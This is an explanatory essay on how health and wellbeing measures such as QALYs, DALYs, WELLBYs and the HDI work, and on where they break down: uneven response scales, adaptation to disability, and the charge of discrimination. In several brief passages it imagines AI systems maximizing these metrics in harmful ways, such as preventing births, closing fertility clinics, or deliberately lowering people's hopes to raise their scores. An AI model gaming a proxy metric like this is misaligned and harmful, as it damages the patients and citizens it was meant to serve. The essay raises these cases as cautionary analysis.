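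Finally, QALYs and DALYs use different baselines. A QALY gain is the difference between two courses of treatment, while a DALY total measures how far people's actual health falls short of a long life without illness. A birth can add many QALYs, but it can only increase the DALY total, so an AI told to minimize that total would have a reason to prevent births.

### Health loss and the worth of a life

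Officially, disability weights measure loss of health, not loss of welfare or how much a life is worth. On this view, blindness can have a weight of 0.187 without implying that blind people live worse lives. Salomon and colleagues add a practical reason for the narrow definition. Countries are more likely to agree about health than about welfare, because how much an illness damages someone's welfare depends on things like insurance and support from other people.

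The position is reasonable for comparing one illness with another, but it is harder to defend when researchers compare illness with death. It makes little sense to ask whether a deaf person is healthier than a dead one, so the web survey asked which health programme brings the greater benefit. Participants could hardly answer that without some view of what makes life worth having.

Disability weights are harder to defend when DALYs guide spending, and Salomon and colleagues hoped theirs would help with cost-effectiveness analysis. Infertility's weight of 0.008 is plausible as a description of health, because someone who can't conceive may be perfectly well otherwise. But a treatment that spares a woman 20 years of infertility then averts only 20 × 0.008 = 0.16 DALYs, the same as giving her about two more months of healthy life. Few people who have longed for a child would consider those benefits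 equal. With the older weight of 0.18, the same treatment would avert 3.6 DALYs.

Anand and Hanson made a general version of this complaint fifteen years before the new weights appeared. They argued that measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources require different information, and that allocating resources to minimize total DALYs is inequitable. A health ministry can accept this and still use DALYs to see where ill health is concentrated, while funding fertility treatment because couples want children and giving extra priority to the poor. The official position is then fairly defensible, because the ministry doesn't rely on DALYs to decide what matters. An AI with DALYs as its only objective would have no other basis for deciding, and it would close the fertility clinic as soon as the money could avert slightly more DALYs elsewhere.

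## What do wellbeing indices measure, and can the answers be added up?

Unlike a DALY total, a wellbeing score can reflect how infertility affects a healthy couple, because people answer survey questions about their lives and not only their health. But to compare fertility treatment with a heart drug, an economist has to add up many people's answers, and nobody has defined how much better a 7 is than a 6.

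### What the surveys ask

The UK's life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The Cantril ladder is a similar question that Gallup uses in surveys around the world and the World Happiness Report uses to rank countries. It asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at step 10 and the worst at step 0, and to say which step they are on. Someone could therefore choose a lower step than last year only because she can now imagine a better life.

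Researchers more interested in feelings ask people how happy or anxious they were yesterday, or prompt them by phone several times a day to record their mood. These answers reflect passing pleasures that a life satisfaction question misses. HM Treasury gives the example of a trip to the cinema, which may make someone happy without any lasting effect on their life satisfaction.

Other indices combine several measures. The Human Development Index (HDI), published by the UN Development Programme, uses life expectancy, schooling and national income per person, and doesn't include questions about how people feel. The Better Life Index, published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers eleven topics, from housing to work-life balance, and visitors to its website can choose the weights. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defines flourishing in terms of happiness and life satisfaction,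 physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. He includes financial security as a means of sustaining them. The Global Flourishing Study surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries on these domains, and AI researchers have adapted the list to test language models.

### What a point of life satisfaction is worth

Suppose a council is considering a befriending scheme for 500 lonely pensioners that would cost £1.2 million. In a trial, a similar scheme raised life satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year and by 0.1 points for the next six months. Each pensioner would gain 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 WELLBYs, for a total of 175. At HM Treasury's price of £13,000 per WELLBY, that is worth about £2.3 million, or between £1.75 million and £2.8 million across its recommended range. A full appraisal would also update the price from 2019 and discount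 the later benefits at 1.5% a year. The scheme looks like good value at any price in the Treasury's range.

The calculation gives every point the same value, no matter who gains it or where on the scale they start. Seven people who each gain 0.1 points count for as much as one person who gains 0.7, and a rise from 2 to 3 counts for as much as a rise from 8 to 9.

The price is much less certain than the range suggests. It is the midpoint of two estimates. Officials got the lower one, about £10,000, by dividing the government's value for a QALY, about £70,000, by seven. They assumed that a healthy person's life satisfaction is about 8 and that a life as bad as death would score about 1. The higher one comes from the relationship between life satisfaction and income. If life satisfaction rises by β points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income, then one point is worth roughly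 M/β to someone with income M. Average earnings of £30,673 and a β of 1.96 give about £15,600.

That value of β is contentious. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) describes 0.35 to 0.5 as the most robust estimate of how much income itself changes life satisfaction in the long run. A β of 0.35 would put the price of one point at around £80,000, which is more than the government's value for a year of healthy life and would make the befriending scheme worth £14 million. Officials rejected such high prices per point largely because they clashed with prices the government already used. That is a sensible reason for a finance ministry, which can't price the same benefit in two very different ways, but it means the £13,000 partly reflects earlier official decisions.

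No newer figure has replaced it. The UK government's 2026 appraisal guidance keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the 2021 document for its value. According to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the parliamentary record, an MP asked the Chancellor in June whether she planned to update that document, and she announced no update.

### A wellbeing score with no wellbeing question

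*Years of Good Life Based on Income and Health* (Cookson, Cotton-Barrett and colleagues, 2016) proposes a "wellbeing QALY" that doesn't use satisfaction surveys. It is intended as an alternative to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which measures benefits by what people would pay for them and so favours the rich. In the paper's example, a billionaire with terminal cancer would pay a billion dollars for three more months of poor-quality life, while a destitute young man can't pay one dollar to cure a skin disease that will ruin his next fifty years.

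In its simplest form, the score for one year is

w = h + u(c) − 1,

where h is the ordinary quality weight and u(c) is the value of the person's income. The function u is 1 at a typical income in a rich country, which they set at $30,000, and 0 at the lowest income at which a healthy life would still be worth living. Between these points it rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

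The choice of minimum income has a large effect on the score. Cookson and colleagues suggest $300 a year, a little under half the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. With that minimum and an income of $15,000, Ruth's u(c) is about 0.91, and a year with untreated heart failure scores 0.6 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.51. The paper also explores a minimum of $10,000, roughly the least a rich country might consider acceptable for its poorest citizens. This lowers u(c) to 0.40 and Ruth's score to 0, which makes her year no better than being dead, although neither her health nor her income has changed. The $300 figure is much more plausible, but data on health and income could not establish it. Cookson and colleagues openly present it as a value judgement for decision-makers.

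### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Economists who use survey answers have to assume that each step on the scale is the same size, although strictly the answers only give an order. Suppose two people in one group both answer 5, and two people in another answer 2 and 7. The first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the steps get larger further up the scale, so that true satisfaction is proportional to the square of the answer, the averages are 25 and (4 + 49)/2 = 26.5, and the second group is better off. Squaring leaves everyone in the same order, so the answers alone can't show which group is better off.

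*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that nearly all happiness research has this problem. Many surveys offer only three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and researchers usually assume that the underlying happiness follows a bell curve. If one group has a higher mean and the other has a wider spread, some way of stretching the scale will always reverse their ranking. For example, replacing each person's happiness x with e^(cx), where c is positive, makes the steps near the top larger. The new average is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), where μ is the old mean and σ² the old variance, so a wider spread raises the average. A group with mean 0.6 and variance 0.8 is ahead of one with mean 0.5 and variance 1.0 when c is below 1, ties with it at c = 1, and falls behind when c is larger. At c = 1, happiness would still be less skewed than incomes are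 in the United States.

Bond and Lang reversed nine well-known findings in this way, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. Their appendix (2018) shows how this works for the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans became much richer over several decades without becoming happier on average. Under the bell-curve assumption, average happiness falls slightly as national income rises, but its spread also narrows. If the steps at the bottom of the scale are larger than those at the top, having fewer very unhappy people counts for more, and Americans did become happier as they became richer.

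One reply is that such reversals may be unlikely even where they are possible. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an essay from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, argues that the steps on a scale needn't be exactly equal to be useful, so researchers should ask how close to equal they are. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) offers some evidence from people's later behaviour. It used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they would move house, separate, leave their job or go into hospital the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted this better than a whole set of facts about income, education, family and work. Most of the margins were small, but it is impressive that one made-up number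 did even as well as those facts. The relationship was also close to a straight line, so a one-point drop raised the chance of these events by a similar amount at most levels of satisfaction.

Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, object that a number can predict things without measuring anything. Beach Boys record purchases would probably predict arthritis, because the band's fans are getting old, but they don't measure health. The comparison is a little unfair to satisfaction scores, because a person who gives her job a 2 is describing the same job she later leaves. The objection to the straight line between scores and leaving is stronger. People's readiness to leave might rise unevenly with their unhappiness, and uneven steps on the scale could cancel this out, producing a straight line.

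Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested how much the problem matters in practice. In their experiments, the steps between people's answers were only mildly uneven. They then reanalysed 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals to see how far the answer scale would have to be stretched to reverse each result. About 20% of the results could be reversed by a stretch no more uneven than their experiments made plausible, and about 60% by some stretch that keeps the answers in order.

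Stretching the scale can't reverse the other 40% because they pass a simple test, which compares the share of each group above a given point on the scale. If one group's share is at least as large at every point, and larger at some, no stretch can rank that group below the other. The groups in the earlier example fail this test. The pair who both answered 5 have more people above a point just over 2, but the pair who answered 2 and 7 have more above a point just over 5. The test still assumes that differences hidden among people who give the same answer don't outweigh the visible ones, which Bond and Lang don't grant.

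Comparisons of size are much less robust than comparisons of direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the estimated harm of unemployment relative to the benefit of income could vary tenfold under plausible stretches of the scale. The higher estimate of the WELLBY's price depends on such a comparison, between a point of life satisfaction and an amount of income. An evaluator can often tell whether an AI tutor made students more or less satisfied without comparing sizes, but an AI that maximizes WELLBYs has to compare them to decide how much job security to give up for how much income.

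### People use the same scale differently

Even if the steps on the scale were equal, one person's 7 might not mean the same as another's. Whenever Bond and Lang had enough data to test whether different groups report happiness in the same way, they rejected the idea, although the test assumes a particular family of curves.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in how people use rating scales. They used calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate things such as the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100, and to answer questions about their own wellbeing. Some people generally gave higher numbers than others, and some used more of the scale. The same habits appeared in their answers about their own lives, and people who rated the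 circles and other items higher also tended to report higher wellbeing.

To correct for this, Benjamin and colleagues described each person's use of the scale with two numbers, one for how far their answers are shifted up or down and one for how far they are stretched. The correction barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the links for anxiety. Allowing for both scale use and random error reduced the variance in reported wellbeing by more than half. People's wellbeing may therefore be considerably more equal than their answers suggest, though the sample was not representative of the population. The correction is incomplete, because only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use carry over from one kind of question to another.

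Two patients can benefit equally from a treatment but report different gains. If one tends to use the whole scale and goes from 4 to 8, while the other stays near the middle and goes from 5 to 7, treating the first yields twice as many WELLBYs per year. In a large randomized trial, such habits roughly balance out between the groups unless the treatment changes how people answer. But an AI that chose patients to maximize WELLBYs would have a reason to prefer those who use more of the scale.

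Some people also use only a few round values on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that this is related to education and, less strongly, to income. It has made education seem to have almost no effect on life satisfaction, or even a negative one, in some studies, and has led researchers to underestimate the effect of income. If β is too low for this reason, a price calculated as M/β is too high, which counts against the evidence for a price of £80,000.

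The way a person uses the scale can also change over time. If a patient's answers recover after an accident, her life may have improved again, or she may have started to use the scale differently. Which of these happened matters a great deal for interpreting adaptation.

### The unknown neutral point

As with Ruth's two extra years, comparing longer lives with better ones requires a neutral point, the score at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes. The first raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by one point for a year, which is worth 1,000 WELLBYs. The second gives 200 people one more year of life at a score of 6. If the neutral point is n, the second programme is worth 200 × (6 − n):

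| Neutral point | Better lives | Longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 |

The choice between the programmes therefore depends on whether the neutral point is above or below 1, which is the figure HM Treasury assumes. The evidence for that figure is thin. Participants in one small British study said they would no longer mind whether they went on living if their life satisfaction were around 2, though they found the bottom of the scale hard to imagine. Officials thought 2 was probably too high, because many more people report scores of 2 or below than take their own lives.

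The argument from suicide is weak. People who find their lives bad may carry on because they hope for improvement, are afraid of dying or don't want to hurt their families, so the point at which someone would choose to die could well be lower than the point at which life stops being good for them. On the other hand, people who describe their health as "very bad" have an average life satisfaction of around 5. A neutral point of 5 would imply that about half of them have lives not worth living, which is hard to believe. A neutral point between 0 and 2 is a reasonable guess, but the table shows that even this range is wide enough to reverse a decision.

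The neutral point doesn't matter when the scores are used only to compare outcomes for people who will be alive either way, because it cancels out. The befriending scheme's 175 WELLBYs would be the same wherever the neutral point was set. A system that also decided who gets life-saving treatment would need a value for the neutral point, and a high value would make it count saving some people's lives as a loss.

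### Combining different measures

No single question is trustworthy on its own, which is a reason to use several. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that Lang would prefer governments to look at indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage, and that Bond considers a single summary score seductive but usually a bad policy. Anyone who combines the indicators into one index has to choose weights, and different weights can change the ranking.

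The HDI scores health, schooling and income each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for schooling and 0.3 for income, while another scores 0.65 for all three. The first country has the higher ordinary average, 0.70 to 0.65. If income counted for half and health and schooling for a quarter each, the first country would fall behind, 0.60 to 0.65.

The method of averaging can also change which country ranks higher. Until 2010 the HDI was an ordinary (arithmetic) mean, so high income could fully make up for poor schooling. That year the UN switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which is lower when the scores are uneven. The first country's score becomes the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.62, which puts it behind the second country's 0.65. The UN also replaced its indicators of schooling and income in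 the same edition, so the changes in real countries' ranks that year don't show the effect of the new mean alone.

The geometric mean can lower the value of an extra year of life relative to income in poor countries, although it sounds fairer and some people see it as a safeguard for AI systems. The HDI's health score rises from 0 to 1 as life expectancy goes from 20 to 85 years, and its income score rises from 0 to 1 with the logarithm of income, from $100 to $75,000. Take a poor country with a life expectancy of 59 and an income of about $730 per person. Under the arithmetic mean, an extra year of life expectancy raises its HDI by as much as an extra $78 of annual income per person. Under the geometric mean, the equivalent is only $38, because the country's income score is low, which makes each improvement in income count for more. In a rich country with a life expectancy of about 82 and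 an income of $54,000, the equivalent is about $5,800 under either mean. The UN may not have intended this change for poor countries, but a government or an AI that maximized the index would trade life expectancy against income at the new rate.

A dashboard reports each measure separately, so it needs no weights. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) tracks 60 measures for the UK and publishes seven headline measures more often. A dashboard works well as an evaluation target, because a minister can see that health has improved while relationships have got worse, and then argue about whether the trade was worth it. It can also supply constraints, such as a rule that no measure may fall. But it gives an AI no single quantity to maximize until someone chooses weights.

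### What the scores track reliably

Life satisfaction is most informative about large, lasting changes in the lives of many people. In the standard example, people who lose their jobs report lower life satisfaction even after researchers adjust for the lost income. A Scottish Government evaluation used this effect to value moves into work in WELLBYs. The direction of the effect is fairly robust even if the steps on the scale are uneven. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that about 94% of results significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the usual 5% level under any rescaling that kept the answers in order. Results that had only just reached the 5% level were much less robust.

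The scores can also help predict serious outcomes. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next twenty years.

Small effects are hard to detect. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Some benefits won't show up even in a much larger survey. HM Treasury warns that a slight improvement in road safety is unlikely to register in wellbeing data, because the people whose lives it saves don't know that they would otherwise have died.

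A hospital checking its AI's discharge plans could therefore learn something useful from the life satisfaction scores of several thousand patients in each group. Ruth's own score is a much poorer guide. If it dropped from 6 to 5 one week, her heart might be getting worse, or she might have slept badly. An AI that changed her treatment after every such drop would often do so for no good reason.

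## What happens to the measures when people adapt?

Maya, an invented patient, is 30 when a car accident paralyses her legs. Her life satisfaction falls from 8 to 4, and three years later it is back up to 7, although her legs are no better. Her disability weight depends on her diagnosis, so she still loses the same fraction of a healthy year every year. Her quality weight may rise gradually, because the EQ-5D includes a question about "usual activities", and someone who has replaced hill walking with chess may no longer report trouble with them. Her loss in WELLBYs shrinks from 4 a year to 1.

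Whether a health service or an AI system should take that smaller loss at face value depends on how common such recoveries are and on why Maya's answer changed.

### How far people adapt to disability

The belief that people get used to almost anything is well known largely because of one small study. The psychologist Philip Brickman thought that people judge their lives against their own recent past, so they soon get used to any gain or loss, an idea known as the "hedonic treadmill". In 1978 Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' average happiness was 4.0, the comparison group's 3.8 and the accident victims' 3.0.

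As Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, the accident victims in the study were significantly less happy than the comparison group, and the winners were slightly happier, though the sample was so small that the winners' difference could be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that winners are no happier than anyone else or that paralysed people are no less happy, though later writers often cited it as proof of both. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on wellbeing, adds that most of the prizes were modest and that nobody replicated the study. The study also surveyed each person only once. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, suggest that outgoing people may be both happier than average and more likely to take up activities that cause spinal injuries. If so, the accident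 victims lost more happiness than a comparison with other people shows.

Panel studies avoid this problem by questioning the same people year after year. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 British people for a shorter time. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. But many of these people were old and in declining health, so their results are not much of a guide for someone like Maya.

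Oswald and Powdthavee used the same British panel and got a different answer. They studied people whose disability stopped them working, and classed the disability as severe if the person also couldn't manage at least one everyday task, such as climbing stairs. On a scale from 1 to 7, moderate disability lowered life satisfaction by 0.41 points at first but by only 0.20 points in people who had been disabled for three years, so they had adapted by about 50%. For severe disability, the loss shrank from 0.60 to 0.41 points, a reduction of a little over 30%.

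These estimates come from a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with the same person in other years. When Oswald and Powdthavee used a random-effects model, which also draws on differences between people, the adaptation disappeared. They suspect that this explains their disagreement with Lucas, whose method was closer to random effects, but they couldn't confirm it. The within-person comparison is probably more reliable, because people who later became disabled were already less satisfied than average, at about 4.8 compared with 5.3. In a comparison between people, this earlier gap can look like a lasting effect of disability. The percentages are still rough, though. Among people who stayed in the panel throughout, adaptation to severe disability was over 60%, and adaptation to moderate disability might have been complete.

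Later studies also differ on how fully people adapt. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) applied a fixed-effects model to the German panel and found that working-age men eventually returned to their earlier level of life satisfaction. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) followed 9,543 people in the UK who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their scores fell sharply and then partly recovered, with large differences between groups.

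Averages also hide large differences between people. *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden* (2024) grouped 450 people by how their life satisfaction changed over 25 years around a loss typical of later life. Life satisfaction fell and never recovered for about 24% of them, recovered gradually for 16% and bounced back quickly for 14%. For the largest group, 46%, it declined slowly throughout, apparently unaffected by the loss.

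The disagreement between studies about adaptation greatly changes the estimated loss. Suppose someone loses 4 points in the first year after an accident, as Maya did, and lives for 40 years after it. She loses 160 WELLBYs in total if she never adapts. If she adapts after the first year, she loses about 113 WELLBYs at 30% adaptation, 82 at 50%, and 4 if she adapts completely.

### What people do and don't get used to

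People seem to adapt much less to unemployment than to most other events. Clark and colleagues used the same method to study six life events in twenty years of German data. Men's life satisfaction was 0.76 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 in their first year of unemployment, and still 0.52 points lower after five years or more. Women's scores followed a similar pattern for the first few years, but too few women remained unemployed after that to tell. For marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, the data were consistent with complete adaptation. Layoffs make sense as an exception to the unemployment result because many people who are laid off soon find other work.

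Researchers agree less about what happens once an unemployed person finds a job. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), based on more than 24,000 Germans, found that people's life satisfaction didn't fully recover even after they returned to work. According to Replication Index, studies with better controls did not find this lasting effect, and most of the harm from unemployment comes from lost income. But Clark and colleagues had already adjusted for household income, so lost income can't explain all of the harm.

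Whether people seem to adapt also depends on the starting point. Many German couples live together for years before they marry. Replication Index describes a study in which single people became happier when they moved in with a partner and happier still around the wedding, then fell back only to their level while living together before marriage. The benefit of marriage therefore wears off when compared with the year before the wedding, but much of it lasts when compared with being single.

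A housing experiment shows how badly adaptation can distort an evaluation. Researchers gave prefabricated houses to randomly chosen families living in cardboard and tin shacks in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The families became much more satisfied with their housing and remained so. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that gain disappeared completely within about 28 months. An evaluator who counted only WELLBYs would conclude that the houses benefited no one after the third year. Replication Index offers a more plausible explanation, that people rarely think about their housing when asked about life as a whole.

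### Four reasons why a score might recover

Maya's score may have risen from 4 to 7 because she actually feels better. Emotions respond more strongly to changes than to steady conditions, and after three years she goes most of the day without thinking about her legs. In that case her loss has shrunk, and it is correct to record a smaller one.

She may also have changed what she does and wants. She has learned to drive an adapted car, and she cares more about chess and less about mountains. This is a real improvement too, though it took effort and possibly money. Indirect evidence for this kind of change comes from a 2014 study that Replication Index discusses, in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with life than people who acquired one later. The number of years since the disability began mattered much less, though it should have mattered more if people simply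 got used to disability with time. People who grow up with a disability form their ambitions around it, whereas Maya had to give some up.

She may instead feel just as she did but use the scale differently. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine someone thinking, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". Health researchers call this response shift, although many use the term more broadly to include changes in what people value. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts "mere relabeling" of this sort with true adaptation.

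Finally, Maya may have stopped hoping. Suppose she would still love to go back to her old job, but the office has no lift and she has given up asking for one. Her score rises as her disappointment fades, even though she values the job as much as ever.

Researchers can look for response shift in several ways. In a "then-test", they ask Maya today to rate her life as it was just after the accident. If she rated it a 4 at the time and now rates it a 6, two of the three points she gained came from using the scale more leniently. But memory is unreliable, and people tend to reconstruct the past from how they feel now. Researchers can also ask her to rate the same fictional person's life just after the accident and again today, much as Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate the darkness of a circle. If the fictional person's score rises too, she is probably using the scale more leniently.

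Using a different kind of measure also helps. When Oswald and Powdthavee replaced life satisfaction with a questionnaire about psychiatric distress, they again found a recovery. They also cite a study that recorded the moods of dialysis patients as they went about their days and found little sign that the patients were less happy than healthy people. These results make it unlikely that adaptation is only a change in how people answer questions. Oswald and Powdthavee's other argument is weaker. They reason that disabled people can't simply have rescaled their answers, because their satisfaction shows a lasting drop. But partial rescaling would also leave a lasting drop, so this argument rules out only complete rescaling.

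Stockel's results are harder to interpret. Life satisfaction recovered more than people's ratings of their own health, so people aren't just rating everything higher. They may have rebuilt the rest of their lives around an illness that is as bad as ever, which would be a real gain. But they may also have lowered their expectations of life while staying realistic about their health.

No questionnaire distinguishes very well between people who have changed their goals and people who have lost hope, because both want less of what they can't have. The best evidence is what a person does when the option returns. If the office installs a lift and Maya goes straight back to work, she was content without the job partly because she had lost hope of returning to it.

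### Whose judgement should set the weights?

The public's weights don't depend on whether patients have adapted, because most respondents only imagine the condition, often inaccurately. When people think about being paralysed, they focus on what they would lose and forget that they would still have friends and work. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, argues that people overestimate the effect of physical illness on wellbeing and underestimate that of at least some mental illnesses. It cites evidence that many people report being reasonably happy even though their lives count as worse than being dead on the older EQ-5D weights.

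Patients generally rate their own conditions higher than the public does. Lundberg notes in *Disability and Health State Utility Values* that the gap varies by group and by aspect of life.

Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5 and patients give it 0.8. The choice between them has opposite effects on two treatments:

| Benefit for one patient | Public's weight (0.5) | Patients' weight (0.8) |
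|---|---|---|
| Ten years cured of the condition | 5 QALYs | 2 QALYs |
| Ten more years of life with the condition | 5 QALYs | 8 QALYs |

Using the public's weight may exaggerate the harm of the condition and undervalue the lives of people who have it. The patients' weight gives their lives more value but cuts the value of a cure by more than half. It also means, perversely, that the better patients cope, the less a health service will spend on curing them.

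The usual argument for asking the public is that taxpayers fund the health service and are all potential patients, so they should decide what it buys. People who haven't yet fallen ill are also like someone choosing insurance, with no stake in one disease over another. Lundberg replies that no one would accept a study that asked a majority what it is like to belong to a minority. A general survey includes some disabled people, but too few to influence the result much. Lundberg also questions whether giving cures a lower value is always a mistake, since studies have found that many disabled people would not choose to become non-disabled.

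However, patients have to use their imagination too, because a time trade-off involves comparing their own state with full health, which they may barely remember or never have known. People can also misjudge the future effects of a major event they have lived through. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a study in which the economists Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer used a survey of more than 30,000 Germans to compare people's predictions of their life satisfaction with what they reported five years later. Those who had recently been through events such as disability, divorce or the death of a partner tended to predict badly.

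It might be fair to use patients' weights for decisions about extending life and the public's for decisions about cures, but a treatment's value would then depend on whether its effects were counted together or separately. Curing someone and giving her ten more years would be worth 10 QALYs if counted as one treatment, but the cure and the extra years, counted separately, could add up to more or less than 10.

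### Weights based on measured wellbeing

Rethink Priorities favours basing the weights on the life satisfaction or moods of people in each health state, instead of asking anyone to compare imagined lives. Researchers would still describe health with the EQ-5D or something broader. Suppose healthy people score 8 on average and, as HM Treasury assumes, a score of 1 is as bad as being dead. A state in which people average 7 would have a weight of (7 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 0.86. If they average 4, the weight is about 0.43.

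Five studies have tried something like this. Most collected people's health and wellbeing answers at the same time and estimated how much lower wellbeing was at each level of each health problem. In all five, mental health problems were associated with the largest differences in wellbeing, while the public's weights put more emphasis on physical problems. A health service that adopted the weights from these studies would therefore move a lot of money into mental health. The estimates are imprecise, and some associate mobility problems with slightly higher wellbeing, probably by chance. Four of the five studies also didn't follow people over time, so they can't show whether poor health makes people unhappy or unhappiness makes their health worse.

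The proposal fixes the problem of imagination but makes adaptation more important. Maya's weight would be 0.43 if researchers surveyed people soon after their accidents and 0.86 if they surveyed them three years later. The researchers also couldn't tell from her answers whether she had found new interests or given up on her job. According to Rethink Priorities, the main users of QALYs and DALYs, including NICE, strongly oppose such weights, partly because they think disability can be bad for someone in ways that don't affect how satisfied she feels. Anyone who holds an objective-list theory will find that objection compelling, but a hedonist will think it irrelevant.

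### Contentment among deprived people

The worry about lost hope is older than the panel studies. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a lack of options has shaped it without the person noticing or choosing it. Deliberately training oneself to want less doesn't count, because the person remains in charge of her wants. By this standard, Maya's interest in chess probably isn't adaptive, but her loss of interest in her job may be.

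The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their reported happiness can make severe deprivation look mild. His best-known evidence is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, though widows were among the most deprived people in India. A government that used those answers to allocate doctors would have sent them to the widowers. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) similarly describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not regard this as a grievance until a government programme reached them. Sen and Nussbaum both conclude that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can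 eat well, read and move about freely.

Critics reply that this lets officials overrule people about their own lives. If a contented widow can be wrong about her health, someone has to decide which other contented people are wrong, and whoever decides is unlikely to be poor themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that the theory can't justify dismissing what disabled people say about their wellbeing. Everyone's preferences adapt to what is possible for them, so adaptation alone doesn't make a preference defective. Anyone who calls a disabled person's contentment suspect has to assume that disability is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. Klausen and colleagues similarly argue that adaptation can be good or bad, depending on how it comes about.

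Nussbaum answers that the state should guarantee opportunities and let people decide whether to use them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, may still choose to fast. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A village loses nothing by getting clean water, but the money for the well might have gone to something the women had asked for. A reasonable compromise is to treat contentment as weak evidence that conditions are good, without overriding what people choose when they have real alternatives.

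Still, none of this can be done with the satisfaction score alone. Replication Index describes life satisfaction as a comparison between a person's actual life and the life she considers ideal. In the simplest version,

satisfaction = 10 − (ideal − actual).

If Maya's ideal is 9 and her actual life is 5, her score is 6. A lift at her office that improves her actual life to 7 raises her score to 8. If nobody builds the lift but her ideal sinks to 7, her score is also 8. Each change is worth 2 WELLBYs a year, and lowering someone's hopes may well be cheaper than building a lift. This would matter a great deal if an AI could lower people's hopes on purpose. An evaluator needs information that isn't in the score, such as whether there is a lift, to tell which change happened.

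## Do QALYs and DALYs discriminate against disabled people?

Suppose that Maya, who still uses a wheelchair, develops a heart condition that will soon kill her unless she has an operation. Her neighbour Tom has the same condition but no disability. The operation would give each of them ten more years. If Tom's quality weight is 1 and Maya's is 0.6, operating on Tom yields 10 QALYs and operating on Maya yields 6.

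Many disabled people consider this discrimination, but for different reasons. Some think the weight of 0.6 is wrong because the public misjudges what living with paralysis is like. Others would object even if the weight were accurate, because they think Maya's disability may make her life harder but shouldn't make saving it count for less. A more radical objection is that paralysis isn't a loss of wellbeing, so any deduction for it reflects prejudice.

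A better survey could resolve only the complaint that the weights are inaccurate. Basing the weights on patients' answers instead of the public's might raise Maya's to 0.8, for instance, but her ten years would still count for less than Tom's.

DALYs can produce the same result. The disability weight for treated spinal cord injury below the neck is 0.296. Saving Maya averts roughly ten years of life lost, but she then lives for ten years with a disability, which adds about 3 DALYs (10 × 0.296). The operation therefore averts about 7 DALYs for her and 10 for Tom. The gap disappears if researchers count only the years of life lost, because the reference life table depends on age, not health. A study of heart disease alone would show the same benefit for both patients, but a study that followed their general health afterwards would not.

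### Double jeopardy

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known version of the complaint about life extension in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). Maya has already had the bad luck to be paralysed, and if a health service maximizes QALYs, her paralysis also lowers her chance of getting life-saving treatment. Harris calls this "double jeopardy". He accepts using QALYs to choose between treatments for the same patient, but not to choose between patients. He thinks Maya and Tom have an equal claim to be saved as long as they both want to go on living.

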